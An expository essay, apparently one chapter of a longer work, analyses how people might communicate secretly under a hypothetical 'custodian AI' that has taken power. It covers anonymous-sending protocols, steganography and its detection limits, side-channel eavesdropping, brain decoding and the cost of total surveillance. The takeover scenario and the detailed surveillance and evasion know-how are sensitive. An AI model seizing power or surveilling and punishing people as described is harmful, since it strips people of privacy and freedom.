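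To send a message, a member writes it in binary and gives a false answer in every round where the digit is 1. The word DAWN takes 20 rounds at five digits a letter. Larger groups can replace the coins with lists of random digits that pairs of members share in advance, and then work from home. In Chaum's proof, these lists act as a one-time pad that hides which member gave the false answers, so computing power doesn't help anyone find the sender.

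If each pair in a group of ten shares a list, the group needs 45 lists, and all nine other members would have to work together to identify the sender. If the ten sit in a ring and share lists only with their neighbours, they need just ten lists, but a member's two neighbours can expose that member by combining their lists.

Two members who send at once garble each other's messages, and each has to wait a random number of rounds before trying again. Deliberate interference is harder to deal with, because one dishonest member can disrupt the channel indefinitely without being traced, as Waidner (1989) notes in *Unconditional Sender and Recipient Untraceability in spite of Active Attacks*. Chaum proposed sending decoys. If someone garbles a decoy, the members reveal all their coins for those rounds, and the culprit has to admit to a false answer or lie about a coin that another member also saw.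 Each time this happens, the group can at least drop one suspicious member or one disputed list.

Even when everything works, the AI can read an announcement that isn't also in cipher, and it knows that one of the ten sent it, so it could punish all ten.

### How many members can be dishonest

Shamir's shares also let people calculate with numbers they keep secret. Suppose Ruth and Lena are willing to act, Omar isn't, and the three want to learn only how many are willing. Each writes 1 for yes or 0 for no, hides it with a random line as before, privately gives one share to each of the other two, and keeps the third.

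| | Ruth's share | Omar's share | Lena's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth: 1 + 4x | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Omar: 0 + 9x | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Lena: 1 + 6x | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Sum, less multiples of 11 | 10 | 7 | 4 |

Everyone adds up the shares they hold and announces the sum. The three sums lie on a new line whose height at zero is the total. Twice 10 minus 7 is 13, which leaves 2 when divided by 11, so two people are willing. In a group this small, the total alone can reveal individual answers. Omar said no, so he knows that both of the others said yes.

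Multiplying hidden numbers lets the group answer any question about its members' inputs, such as whether enough people are willing, without revealing the total. But when members multiply their shares of two lines, the results lie on a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Hiding the inputs from any one member therefore takes at least three members, and hiding them from any t members who pool what they know takes at least 2t + 1. The members then share their results again to turn the parabola back into a line, so that they can continue calculating.

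Ben-Or and colleagues proved that this works for every calculation as long as fewer than half the members pool their information. If those members may also lie and break the rules, they must number fewer than a third. A group of ten can therefore tolerate four who only pool information, or three who also cheat. These limits can't be improved in general when members only have private channels between pairs. Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård (1988) independently found essentially the same results in *Multiparty Unconditionally Secure Protocols*. According to *Verifiable secret sharing and multiparty protocols with honest majority*, an honest majority is enough if everyone can also make announcements that the whole group hears, so the group of ten can then tolerate four cheats.

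These theorems guarantee that the group gets the right answer for the inputs its members give, but not that an informer's input is true. A group also can't know how many of its members are dishonest, so an AI with enough informers could exceed any of these limits without anyone noticing.

### Cards and coins that nobody else sees

All of these methods depend on some things staying hidden. In the five-card trick, an observer who counts the cards in each cut can work out both answers from the final circle. Kim and Cetinkaya mention that even human players can sometimes follow a cut, and that other researchers suggested a faster shuffle to prevent this. A good camera could probably follow the faster shuffle too. At the dinner table, anyone who sees all three coins can identify the sender by comparing them with what each person announced.

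Coins have one advantage over cards: a group can toss them years before it needs the results, whereas Ruth and Omar have to hide their cards from the AI every time they play. If the members exchanged their lists before the AI took power and can still read them unobserved, they can announce their answers in front of cameras.

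## Hiding that a message is being sent

Ciphertext from a one-time pad looks exactly like random letters, so it stands out in an ordinary note between friends. If a custodian AI finds AQGE at the bottom of a note about the garden, it can't work out the message, but it can tell that there probably is one and lock up both friends.

Randomness drew attention to an American military channel. Every GPS satellite broadcasts a 176-bit field for "special messages" whose contents the military had never explained. Steven Murdoch, now a professor of security engineering at University College London, noticed as a graduate student that the data looked random. *The U.S. Military Quietly Turned GPS Into a Global 'Numbers Station'* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that Murdoch suspected encryption from the start because random data is very unusual in nature. He later collected 3,994 different messages. *The Quiet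 Numbers Station* (Bentham's Gaze, 2026), a blog post on the results, reports that a statistical model needed an average of 131.5 bits to describe each message, compared with 132.0 bits for randomly generated messages. Murdoch still can't read them, but he thinks they carry keys for military receivers.

### The prisoners' problem

Steganography is hiding the existence of a secret message. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* retells the story that the Greeks learned of the Persian king Xerxes' intentions from a message under the wax of a writing tablet.

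The modern theory starts with a puzzle that the American cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter and will put them both in solitary confinement if he sees anything in cipher, so they have to hide their ciphertext in letters that look innocent. The warden knows every method of hiding, but not the key the prisoners share. Simmons's real concern was arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear sites that would report the number of missiles but not their location, so each had to know how the other's equipment might secretly send out more information.

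A custodian AI would be in the warden's position. Suppose the two friends hide one binary digit in each sentence of their letters, with an odd number of words for 1 and an even number for 0. They first encipher the message with a key of coin tosses, so the digits they hide look random. To send a 1, the writer might change "We had rain again on Tuesday", which has six words, to "We had rain on Tuesday", which has five. The writer would have to change about half the sentences. Anderson described a similar scheme in which a computer works out a digit from each sentence and beeps if the digit is wrong.

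### Measuring how well a message is hidden

People don't write odd and even sentences equally often. Suppose 60% of one friend's ordinary sentences have an odd number of words. Sentences that hide digits will have an odd number only half the time, and A can look for the difference. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, describes a way to measure such differences that comes from the cryptographer Christian Cachin. It is the relative entropy between ordinary messages and messages with hidden content:

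D(P‖Q) = the sum, over every possible x, of P(x) × log₂(P(x) / Q(x)).

P(x) is the probability of x in ordinary letters, and Q(x) is its probability in letters with hidden content. For the word counts, this gives

0.6 × log₂(0.6 / 0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.5) ≈ 0.029 bits per sentence.

A gains about this much evidence from each sentence, and the evidence adds up if the sentences are independent. After 100 sentences A has 2.9 bits, which typically favours the true explanation by between 7 and 8 to 1. After 500 sentences the odds are more than 20,000 to 1.

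A can make two kinds of mistake. It can accuse an innocent writer, with probability α, or miss a hidden message, with probability β. Someone who accuses people at random has α + β = 1. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, use a standard inequality that limits how far any test can improve on this. With D in bits, it is roughly

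α + β ≥ 1 − √(0.35 D).

After one sentence the sum is still about 0.9, so A has learned very little. If D is zero, A can only guess, however much computing power it has.

But D is zero only if letters with hidden content have exactly the same probabilities as ordinary letters in every respect. A friend who knew about the 60% could correct for it, but A could then look at the commas, the way long sentences follow short ones, or how soon after a storm the writer usually mentions the garden. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field, notes that perfect security requires the sender to know the distribution of ordinary messages.

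A superintelligence would probably know the friends' writing habits better than they do. Few people could say what share of their own sentences have an odd number of words, but anyone with a few hundred of their letters could find out by counting. This is an inference from much simpler programs, which already find habits that people don't notice, such as the patterns in the made-up digits that Schulz and colleagues collected.

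Anderson warned that a smarter warden might have a better model of ordinary text than the prisoners do, and that they then couldn't estimate how much was safe to hide. If the prisoners had a perfect model of their own writing, they could run it backwards to turn ciphertext into natural-looking letters, and the warden would have to let them through. But they can't do that with a pencil, and any computer good enough to help them would probably belong to the AI.

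### Two ways to hide a message exactly

The friends can avoid the problem if their letters normally contain something random. Suppose they play a dice game by post and report their rolls to each other. They already have a table that turns two dice into a letter of the alphabet, in which DAWN is 1 4, 1 1, 4 5, 3 2. Their key is eight secret die rolls. They add one roll to each of these eight numbers and subtract 6 from any sum above 6.

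| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Key | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Rolls reported | 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

The reported rolls have the same probabilities as rolls of a fair die, so the relative entropy is zero. Anderson wrote that a purist might trust only channels of this kind, where the sender chooses random values that the recipient can recover. The dice channel works only if the AI does not see the real dice and allows such games. The AI could also offer to roll the dice for everyone, so that the sender could no longer choose the results.

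The other method is to write letters until one carries the right digit. One friend writes an ordinary letter and counts its words. An odd total stands for 1 and an even total for 0. If the total matches the digit to send, the friend posts the letter. If it doesn't, which happens about half the time, the friend burns the letter and writes another. The preference for odd sentences hardly matters here, because it nearly cancels out in the total. With ten independent sentences, the chance of an even total differs from one half by only about one in twenty million.

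The writer only has to keep writing ordinary letters, and doesn't need to know what makes them ordinary. Ker includes this approach among the theoretically perfect ones but notes that it takes a lot of work and can carry only a very small message. Its weak point is that a second letter about the same week, written just after burning the first, might be shorter or a little stiffer than an ordinary letter, and a superintelligence could be good at spotting that.

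### The square root law

If the friends can't hide messages perfectly, they can hide less and hope that the traces get lost in the normal variation of their writing. Suppose they write n sentences and hide digits in m of them. The share of odd sentences then falls from 60% by 10 × m/n percentage points. For small changes like this, relative entropy grows with the square of the change, so each sentence gives A about 0.03 × (m/n)² bits, and all n sentences together give it

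n × 0.03 × (m/n)² = 0.03 × m²/n.

To keep this total fixed, m can grow only as fast as the square root of n.

| Sentences written | Digits hidden | Total evidence in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 |

With 100 times as much text, the friends can hide only 10 times as many digits. In 10,000 ordinary sentences, A expects 6,000 with an odd number of words, give or take about 49. Hiding 100 digits lowers the expected number by 10, well within the normal variation. If the friends kept hiding a digit in every tenth sentence, the expected number would fall by 100 and the change would start to stand out.

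At 20 sentences a week, 10,000 sentences take nearly ten years. The 100 hidden digits would spell 20 characters of text. The rate also keeps falling, because A can store all the letters and pool the evidence. The first ten digits need 100 sentences, the next ten need 300 more, and the ten after that need 500 more.

The friends also have to agree in secret on which sentences carry digits. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 sentences out of 100, so a random choice uses 44 bits of key, plus 10 more to encipher the digits. Ker points out that a key for choosing places at random can be longer than the message.

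These figures come from a very simple model of writing, but the law holds more widely. Filler, Ker and Fridrich proved it in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) for material in which each element depends on the one before, and Ker reports that it also holds for working detectors of hidden data in images. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends caution about such results, because under other assumptions the amount of hidden content can grow in proportion to the length of the text. It does so with perfect methods such as the dice game.

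The basic square root law assumes that the detector knows ordinary messages perfectly. In *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010), Ker found a parallel to it for detectors with imperfect knowledge, so the friends may face a similar limit even if a superintelligence's model of their writing is imperfect.

A weak test could still be useful to a custodian AI. Suppose one person in 10,000 hides messages, and the test catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of innocent people. In a city of a million, it flags 90 senders and about 10,000 others. A human police force could hardly follow that many people. An AI with enough machines could watch them all, and it might be willing to punish the innocent too.

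### Faint radio signals

Bash and colleagues proved a similar law for radio. A sender transmits so weakly that an eavesdropper can't easily tell the signal from background noise. The recipient also hears noise, so the sender has to repeat or spread out each digit. With 100 times as many transmissions, the sender can again get only about 10 times as many digits through at the same risk of detection. Anyone who sends much more will either fail to get the message across or expose the signal, even to an eavesdropper who measures only its total power.

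Sender and receiver need a shared secret here too, and in one version of the scheme it works like a one-time pad. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) explains that interference can remove the limit on how much they can send undetected, if it keeps the eavesdropper unsure how loud the background should be. People under a custodian AI would need radios that the AI didn't make, and might do better with letters.

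### Rewriting the letters

The AI could destroy hidden digits without finding them by rewording every letter, keeping the meaning but changing the word counts. Anderson noted that a warden with a good enough model can replace hidden content with noise whenever that content separates cleanly from the open content. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, found that if no secret key protects the hidden channel, the number of errors needed to destroy it grows no faster than the square root of the length of the text. Spreading such a message over a longer text makes it less robust.

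With a secret key, the friends can keep the AI from knowing which sentences to change, but this helps little if the AI rewords them all. They would then have to hide their digits in the meaning, for example by mentioning the garden or leaving it out, which amounts to a prearranged signal.

### Who writes to whom

Traffic analysis means drawing conclusions from who communicates with whom, when and how much, without reading the content. Suppose Ruth sends ciphertexts to Omar and Lena on Monday, each of them writes to four more people on Tuesday, and all eleven buy train tickets on Wednesday. A can guess who leads the group, who passes on orders and which train to watch.

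Murdoch worked out the purpose of the GPS messages in much the same way. His article *The Empty Field that Wasn't*, in Inside GNSS, analyses 12.16 million observations from 2007 to early 2026. On 26 May 2011, all 31 operational satellites sent the same pattern within a few hours. Ferreira reports that Murdoch matched such changes to dates in a 2015 presentation on a military system for distributing keys by satellite. The satellites also often sent a standard test pattern, which suggested that they had no message loaded.

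Shannon proposed sending enciphered blanks when there is nothing to say, but steady ciphertext is still conspicuous. Hiding digits in ordinary letters works better against traffic analysis, provided the friends already have a reason to write. If two strangers in different towns suddenly start exchanging weekly letters about gardening, A can notice the new correspondence without finding any hidden digits.

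### Numbers stations

Intelligence services have long used shortwave radio to hide who receives a message. A numbers station reads out groups of digits, and an agent within range copies and deciphers them with a one-time pad. Anyone can listen, as RTE Brainstorm's *How the Iran war has seen the return of Cold War spycraft* (2026) explains, so the broadcast doesn't identify the recipient.

A new radio station began reading numbers in Persian on 28 February 2026, about 12 hours after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. *V32*, a page by the radio enthusiasts' group Priyom, describes the station's later format. Each transmission has six messages, and each message has 181 groups of five digits after its header and takes exactly 20 minutes. The number and length of the messages never change, so a listener can't tell how much real traffic there is.

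The station did much less to hide the sender. Hobbyists traced the signal to a US military base near Stuttgart, and early broadcasts contained Windows system sounds and warning tones from an American military radio. Priyom believes the station is a US intelligence operation, although RFE/RL's *Random Numbers, Persian Code* reports several competing theories. A jammer drowned out the numbers from 4 March, and the station moved to another frequency.

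A numbers station can broadcast openly because its transmitter is in a country that the listener's enemies can't easily reach. If a custodian AI controlled the whole world, there would be no such country. Resisters could instead hide a digit in something public, such as the word count of a weekly column in a local newspaper. The AI wouldn't know which readers were counting the words, but the columnist would still be identifiable.

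### What a few digits can do

The draft-burning method lets the friends send one bit in each letter they mail. A page of ordinary English with 2,000 characters contains about 3,000 bits, so sending it at one letter a week would take about 58 years.

Five binary digits can pick one of 32 plans, and a single digit can mean "go ahead" or "wait". A few digits are therefore useful to people who have already met and agreed on what each signal means, but nearly useless for recruiting a stranger, settling an argument or changing a plan that has gone wrong.

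## Physical surveillance: reading the message before it is enciphered

A friend who needs to explain a change of plan has to send more than a few digits. The sender thinks of the explanation and usually writes it down before enciphering it, and the receiver reads it after deciphering. The endpoints of the exchange are the places and moments where somebody writes, reads, speaks or thinks the plaintext. The pad protects the message only between the endpoints.

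### What the proof leaves out

The proof of perfect secrecy assumes that the AI has only the ciphertext. Suppose it also has an observation w, such as a photograph of the desk or a recording of the pencil. Bayes' rule then gives

P(M = m | C = c, W = w) = P(M = m) × P(W = w | M = m, C = c) / P(W = w | C = c).

The first factor is still the prior, because the ciphertext alone does not change the probability of any message. The rest depends on how well the observation fits each message. A clear photograph of the word DAWN fits no other message, so the probability of DAWN rises to almost 1. A photograph of the key page has the same effect.

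Blurred observations are also more useful than they look, because a sender working on paper gives a sensor two chances to identify each letter. Say a sensor reads a handwritten letter correctly 75% of the time and makes every possible mistake equally often. The sender writes the D of DAWN with the key letter X below it, and the AI later intercepts their sum, the ciphertext letter A. If the sensor's two readings add up to the intercepted letter, as they do for more than half of the letters, both are right 99.6% of the time. For another 37.5% of the letters, exactly one reading is right, so the AI has two candidates for the plaintext letter and can pick the one that makes a word.

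In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Georgetown University researcher Andrew Lohn (2025) thought it unlikely that even a superhuman AI could break limits like Shannon's, and more likely that it would find unexpected ways to invalidate the assumptions behind them. Lohn saw some good news for defenders in this, because they can concentrate on the smaller job of protecting those assumptions. But that job is much easier for a company that can lock its own server room than for people under a custodian AI, who might live in buildings that the AI put up and write with pens that it made.

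### Reading the writing hand

An ordinary camera can capture legible handwriting if it is close enough or can zoom in. A high-definition picture is 1,920 pixels wide. If it covers a room six metres across, a letter 5 mm wide spans fewer than two pixels, too few to read. If the camera zooms in until the picture covers half a metre, the same letter spans 19 pixels, more than enough to read.

Radar can read handwriting from the next room. *RadSee* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 6 GHz radar built from about $500 of parts, plus a laboratory receiver to digitise the signal. The radar sends radio waves through the wall and measures the phase of the reflection from the writer's hand, meaning the wave's position in its cycle. A hand movement of one millimetre shifts the phase by about 14 degrees, and each letter produces its own pattern of shifts. The team trained a neural network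 on 18 people and tested it on 12 others, who each wrote 300 random characters on paper while sitting a metre behind an office partition wall.

The network correctly identified 75% of the characters from a set of 62 letters and digits, where guessing would get under 2%. When the writers copied a news article, it got between 40% and 56% of the words right, and a free spelling corrector raised the average to 87%. In one case the radar read "mgfavouriteffruitlqapple" and the corrector changed it to "my favourite fruit is apple". Shrinking the letters to 3 mm lowered the accuracy only to 68%.

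The wall matters much more than the size of the writing.

| Wall between radar and writer | Characters identified |
|---|---|
| Plasterboard | 78% |
| Vinyl or wood | 77% |
| Brick | 24% |
| Concrete or a metal door | 0% |

The radar also had to be behind the wall the writer was facing, because a person's torso blocks much of the signal. An ordinary Wi-Fi receiver picked up nothing useful in the same setting.

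A spelling corrector can't fix errors in reading a random key, so if someone wrote out only a page of a pad, this radar would recover about three letters in four. If they then enciphered a message on paper, the AI could use the check described above to correct many of the radar's errors.

Handwriting also makes a noise, which *WritingHacker*, a 2016 system by Yu, Jin and Nahrstedt, recorded with a phone touching the writer's desk. The system recognised about 50 to 60% of words under favourable conditions, provided the person wrote in a certain print style. The language models that correct such guesses have since become far better, so a new attempt would probably recognise more words.

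A pen could itself record what its owner writes. *Write on Paper and Get the Online Digital Trace* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs writing on ordinary paper using motion sensors in a pen from the German company STABILO. Its makers intend it for uses such as teaching children to write, and have compressed the AI to run inside the pen. *Handwritten Digit Leakage from Smartphone Motion Sensors* (2026) found that a phone's motion sensors reveal digits its owner draws on the screen, even when the owner barely moves the phone. The study gave its classifier the start and stop times of the drawing, which a real eavesdropper would have to work out. Still, people who write secrets under a custodian AI would be safer using a pencil they had made themselves.

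### Typing as a substitution cipher

A recording of somebody typing is much like a message in a simple substitution cipher. Each key makes a slightly different sound, so each sound stands for a letter, and the listener has to work out which. *Transforming Keystroke Noise to Text* (Okada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) solved this without any sample of the victim's keyboard. Its program groups similar sounds, lists likely letters for each group, and uses a language model to find the assignment that gives sensible English. It then updates these lists using the words identified with high confidence, and repeats the process 50 times.

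They tested it on four laptops and three business emails of about 430 characters each. The score below is one minus the share of characters that need correcting.

| Keystrokes heard | Average score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.442 |
| 150 | 0.941 |
| 200 | 0.977 |

An older decoding method scored only 0.397 at 150 keystrokes, even with a language model correcting its output. A noiseless substitution cipher becomes solvable at around 28 letters, so the imperfect sounds mean a listener needs about five times as much text. The listener can still read nearly everything after only two or three sentences.

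With a contact microphone on the other side of a wall, the program reached about 0.9 after 150 to 250 keystrokes. However, the rooms were quiet, and a person checked the detected keystrokes and picked out one press of the space bar by ear. The method depends on English being predictable, and Okada and colleagues say it does not target random strings. Somebody typing out a one-time pad on a typewriter would therefore be safe from it at first, but an AI that had already learned the typewriter's sounds from ordinary correspondence could try to use them to recover the pad.

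Methods that train on labelled recordings can recognise individual keys without relying on patterns in the language, but they are less accurate on unfamiliar keyboards. Maurya (2026), in *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards*, recorded 53 people on 37 laptop keyboards and found that strong existing models lost about 40 percentage points of accuracy on a keyboard absent from their training data, because they had largely learned how each keyboard sounds. Training a model to ignore differences between keyboards cut the loss to under 18 points.

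### Listening without a microphone

Searching a room for microphones may not protect a whispered conversation, because sound also makes objects vibrate, and a camera can record the vibrations. In 2014, Abe Davis and colleagues recovered sound from high-speed video of vibrating objects. Bagon, Kichler and Sheinin (2026), in *Hearing the Room Through the Shape of the Drum*, call this approach "generally impractical" with a camera alone, because the movements are so small. They instead shone a grid of 100 laser dots on an object to magnify the movements optically, and filmed the dots at 22,000 frames a second.

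A single laser dot on a crisp packet gave excellent sound. With all 100 dots and a model of how each object vibrates, the team also recovered sound from a drum, a picture frame and a yoga block. The objects stood about 50 cm from the camera, and the sound was music from a loudspeaker about 150 cm away. The team didn't test the method on people whispering across a street, and the laser is noticeable.

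Other methods work at longer range or through obstacles. *We Can Hear You with mmWave Radar!* (2025) describes Lamphone, an earlier system that recovered speech from up to 35 metres away by measuring the flicker of light from a vibrating bulb. Most of these experiments get their sound from loudspeakers, which vibrate more than a lampshade near a quiet conversation. *Event2Audio* (2025), for example, filmed a loudspeaker's membrane and scored 0.74 on a standard measure of intelligibility where 1 is perfect. *Who Speaks What from Afar* (2025) is an exception. It uses a radar that samples vibrations about 10,000 times a second to eavesdrop on people talking face to face.

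For a custodian AI, a hidden microphone would usually be simpler and better than any of these. The research matters because adversary B, which has sensors in many places but not everywhere, may cover more places than it seems to, including rooms with no microphone.

### Recognising people by Wi-Fi

The AI can also learn who attended a meeting without hearing it. Many Wi-Fi devices regularly report to their access point how its signal reaches them, so that it can aim its transmissions. These reports are unencrypted, and anyone nearby can record them with ordinary equipment. A person walking through the room changes the signal in a way that depends on their body and gait.

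In *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) recorded 197 people walking along a set path and got usable reports for 161 of them. A fairly simple neural network identified the walkers with 99.5% accuracy. The network needs earlier recordings of each person, but those are easy to collect. It can learn how people walk while the phones they carry identify them, and later recognise them when they leave their phones at home. Todt and colleagues found no promising way to prevent this.

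The accuracy would probably be lower outside the laboratory. Each participant came for at most an hour, so the network apparently trained and tested on walks from the same visit, in the same clothes and shoes. It also only had to distinguish among 161 known people walking one route, which is much easier than identifying a stranger in a city. A custodian AI could narrow the choice with other data on who was nearby.

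### What it takes to watch everyone

Adversary C observes every person all the time. One compressed video stream with sound needs about one megabit a second. For 8 billion people that comes to

8 × 10⁹ × 10⁶ bits = 8 × 10¹⁵ bits = 10¹⁵ bytes every second,

or one petabyte a second. A year of it would fill about a billion hard drives of 30 terabytes each. Cameras that drew five watts apiece would use 40 gigawatts, roughly 1% of the electricity that the world generates.

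The AI would not need to keep all this video. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day produces about 100 kilobytes of text, so a transcript of everything 8 billion people say in a day would take up less than one petabyte, which is less than the cameras produce in a second. The cameras could process most of the video on the spot and save only the parts in which somebody picks up a pencil.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nick Bostrom, 2019) imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and human officers review what it finds. Bostrom calculated that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world output. For 8 billion people, that is $1.1 trillion a year. He did not claim that the price had already fallen that far.

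The biggest change since then is the fall in the price of interpreting what the cameras record. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, running a model that matched GPT-3.5 on a common test cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. Tokens are the small pieces into which a model divides text or pictures. If a picture takes 250 tokens and a model processes one picture of each person every ten seconds, watching one person for a year takes about 790 million tokens, which would cost $15,800 at the 2022 price and $55 at the 2024 price.

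One picture every ten seconds is too few to follow a pencil, but enough to detect that someone has sat down to write and trigger closer monitoring. Monitoring the world for Bostrom's $140 therefore no longer looks far-fetched, though installing and maintaining billions of cameras could easily cost more than the analysis. A custodian AI would not pay market prices or need human officers, but it would need factories, power stations and time. C is therefore more plausible decades after a takeover than in the first few months.

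### Reading the brain

C's cameras and microphones can record what people write and say, but C has to infer the thoughts they keep to themselves. Brain decoding could expose those thoughts too.

In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published a decoder that turned brain scans into continuous text. They trained it on three people, who each listened to 16 hours of stories in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain. The decoder could produce the gist of a new story that they heard or silently told themselves, though mostly in different words. It hardly worked on people it had not been trained on. The participants could also defeat it by thinking of something else, such as animal names.

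Later systems are more accurate, but they still require a lot from the person. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) introduced Brain2Qwerty, an AI system that reconstructs sentences from brain activity recorded while people type them. The study tested it on 35 volunteers using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, and electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical signals on the scalp. The system got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG.

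For the second version, Zhang, Levy and colleagues recorded nine people for ten hours each as they typed 22,000 sentences in total (*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, 2026). The system got 39% of words wrong on average, and 22% for the best participant, according to The Decoder. Each doubling of the training data brought a similar improvement, so a custodian AI with thousands of hours from one person might do much better. But the system learns from people typing inside a helmet-like scanner, as The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) points out. It decodes brain activity as someone prepares to press keys, and the AI could learn the same sentences by watching the keyboard.

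Silent speech is closer to private thought. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) worked with four people who had lost clear speech to motor neurone disease or a stroke. All four had electrodes implanted in the part of the brain that controls movement. Three of them silently said whole sentences the team had given them, while a computer decoded the words.

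| System | Equipment | What the person did | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain2Qwerty, first version | MEG scanner | Typed memorised sentences | 32% of characters |
| Brain2Qwerty, second version | MEG scanner | Typed for ten hours | 39% of words |
| Kunz and colleagues, 50 possible words | Brain implant | Silently said given sentences | 14–33% of words |
| Kunz and colleagues, 125,000 possible words | Brain implant | Silently said given sentences | 26–54% of words |

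The team also looked for inner speech that participants had not been told to produce. When two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, the decoder picked up rising numbers. When participants thought about a favourite film quotation or something from their own lives, it produced mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase.

None of these methods could read a person secretly from across a room. The brain's magnetic field is many millions of times weaker than the Earth's, and MEG sensors have to sit close to the head, usually in a shielded room. The AI could force people into scanners or operate on them, and a superintelligence might invent better sensors. But a decoder also needs hours of training data, recorded while the AI knows what the person is hearing, typing or trying to say. People can refuse to provide this data or deliberately spoil it, at least until the AI punishes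 them.

### Darkness, touch, noise and shielding

Against adversary B, the friends can try to find or make a place that its sensors don't cover. Turning off the light stops ordinary cameras, but infrared cameras can still detect warm hands, and microphones and radar don't need light. *RadEye* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used radar to tell whether a person's eyes moved up, down, left or right, with 90% accuracy. Darkness therefore doesn't hide even very small movements from radar, though this is a long way from working out what someone is reading.

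Touch is harder to observe. Two people can spell words into each other's palms under a blanket, which makes almost no sound and hides their hands from cameras. They can also prick the letters of a pad into card in braille and read them with a fingertip inside a coat pocket. Radar might still detect the fingers moving, but the RadSee paper says a writer's own body would probably block much of the signal, and two people sitting close together with their hands between them would block more.

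Background noise gives only limited protection. Okada and colleagues recorded a typist while playing noise at up to 60 decibels, about the level of ordinary conversation. Even 40 to 50 decibels degraded their recordings through a wall. But a contact microphone three metres away on the same desk gave good results at every level of steady hiss, and clearly failed only with a babble of voices at 60 decibels. An AI with several microphones in the room could separate the sounds better than a single recorder can. If the friends covered their voices with music from a radio, the AI could also subtract the music, because it would know exactly what the radio was playing.

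Shielding works well against sensors outside the room. The RadSee radar read nothing through concrete or metal, so a cellar might be the best room to use. Bagon and colleagues suggest protecting sensitive places from laser listening with light-absorbing or mirror-like materials, or by deliberately shaking the objects the laser targets. Shielding doesn't stop a sensor already inside the room, perhaps in a pen or a light fitting, and the friends can't be sure of finding one that a superintelligence has hidden. A flat lined with metal sheets would also attract attention, for the same reason ciphertext does.

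Even with all of these measures, the friends have to guess where B's sensors are. One wrong guess may expose the whole pad, and they probably won't find out. None of the measures works against C, because it has a sensor wherever they go.

### Keeping the key in memory

The friends can protect themselves better if the sender does the sum mentally and writes only the ciphertext. A radar or microphone that picks up every pencil stroke then reveals only AQGE, which the AI was going to intercept anyway. A camera can still read the key from the pad on the desk, unless the sender has memorised the key and works without the pad.

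Few people could memorise the 1,460 letters that a year of daily four-letter messages requires. But with an agreed list of 26 messages, one key letter can encipher any of them, so 30 memorised letters are enough for 30 messages. Suppose "meet at dawn" is D on the list and the next memorised letter is X. The sender adds them mentally and writes A. The receiver remembers the same X, subtracts it and gets D. Neither has written or spoken the plaintext, or kept a pad that the AI could find. They have to remember which letters they have used, since a receiver who is one place out gets the wrong message from the list without any warning.

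Against B, the only remaining weak point is the meeting where the friends agreed on the list and the letters. The method can even work against C, if they met before C began watching and have never since written or said which letter stands for which message. C could then intercept the letter A and watch both friends constantly without learning from the letter itself which of the 26 messages it carried.

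Brain implants might change that. People often do sums by talking to themselves silently, and counting is one of the few kinds of unprompted inner speech that Kunz and colleagues decoded. One of their participants produced a weaker signal when remembering arrows as pictures than as words, so a person who could picture the letters might be harder to read.

Under C, the friends also can't replace the letters they use. To agree on new ones they would have to speak, write or touch, and C would observe it. Thirty letters memorised before the takeover are enough for 30 short messages in a lifetime.

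## Informers, prediction and organising under close watch

The two friends can rely on thirty memorised letters because they trust each other. A plot that could threaten a custodian AI needs dozens of people, and any one of them might tell the AI. The AI would then not need to break a cipher or watch anybody's desk.

### How large a group can stay free of informers

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 189,000 informers in 1989, according to a study by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs reported in DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008). That was roughly one in 87 of the country's about 16.4 million people.

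If a share p of the population informs and a group recruits n people at random, the chance that none of them is an informer is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| People recruited | One informer in 87 | One informer in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 59% |
| 10 | 89% | 35% |
| 20 | 79% | 12% |
| 50 | 56% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 31% | 0.003% |

At the Stasi's density of informers, a group of 50 has a slightly better than even chance of containing none. An organiser who wants that chance to be at least 90% can take on at most nine recruits. If one person in ten informs, the organiser can take on only one.

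People who recruit friends they have known since childhood should do better than the table suggests, because they aren't choosing at random. But the Stasi also chose where to place its informers. *The Stasi Files Unveiled* notes that they were more concentrated in church organisations and opposition groups, where they could make up a fairly high share of the members. The right-hand column may therefore be more accurate for the groups that a government most wants to stop.

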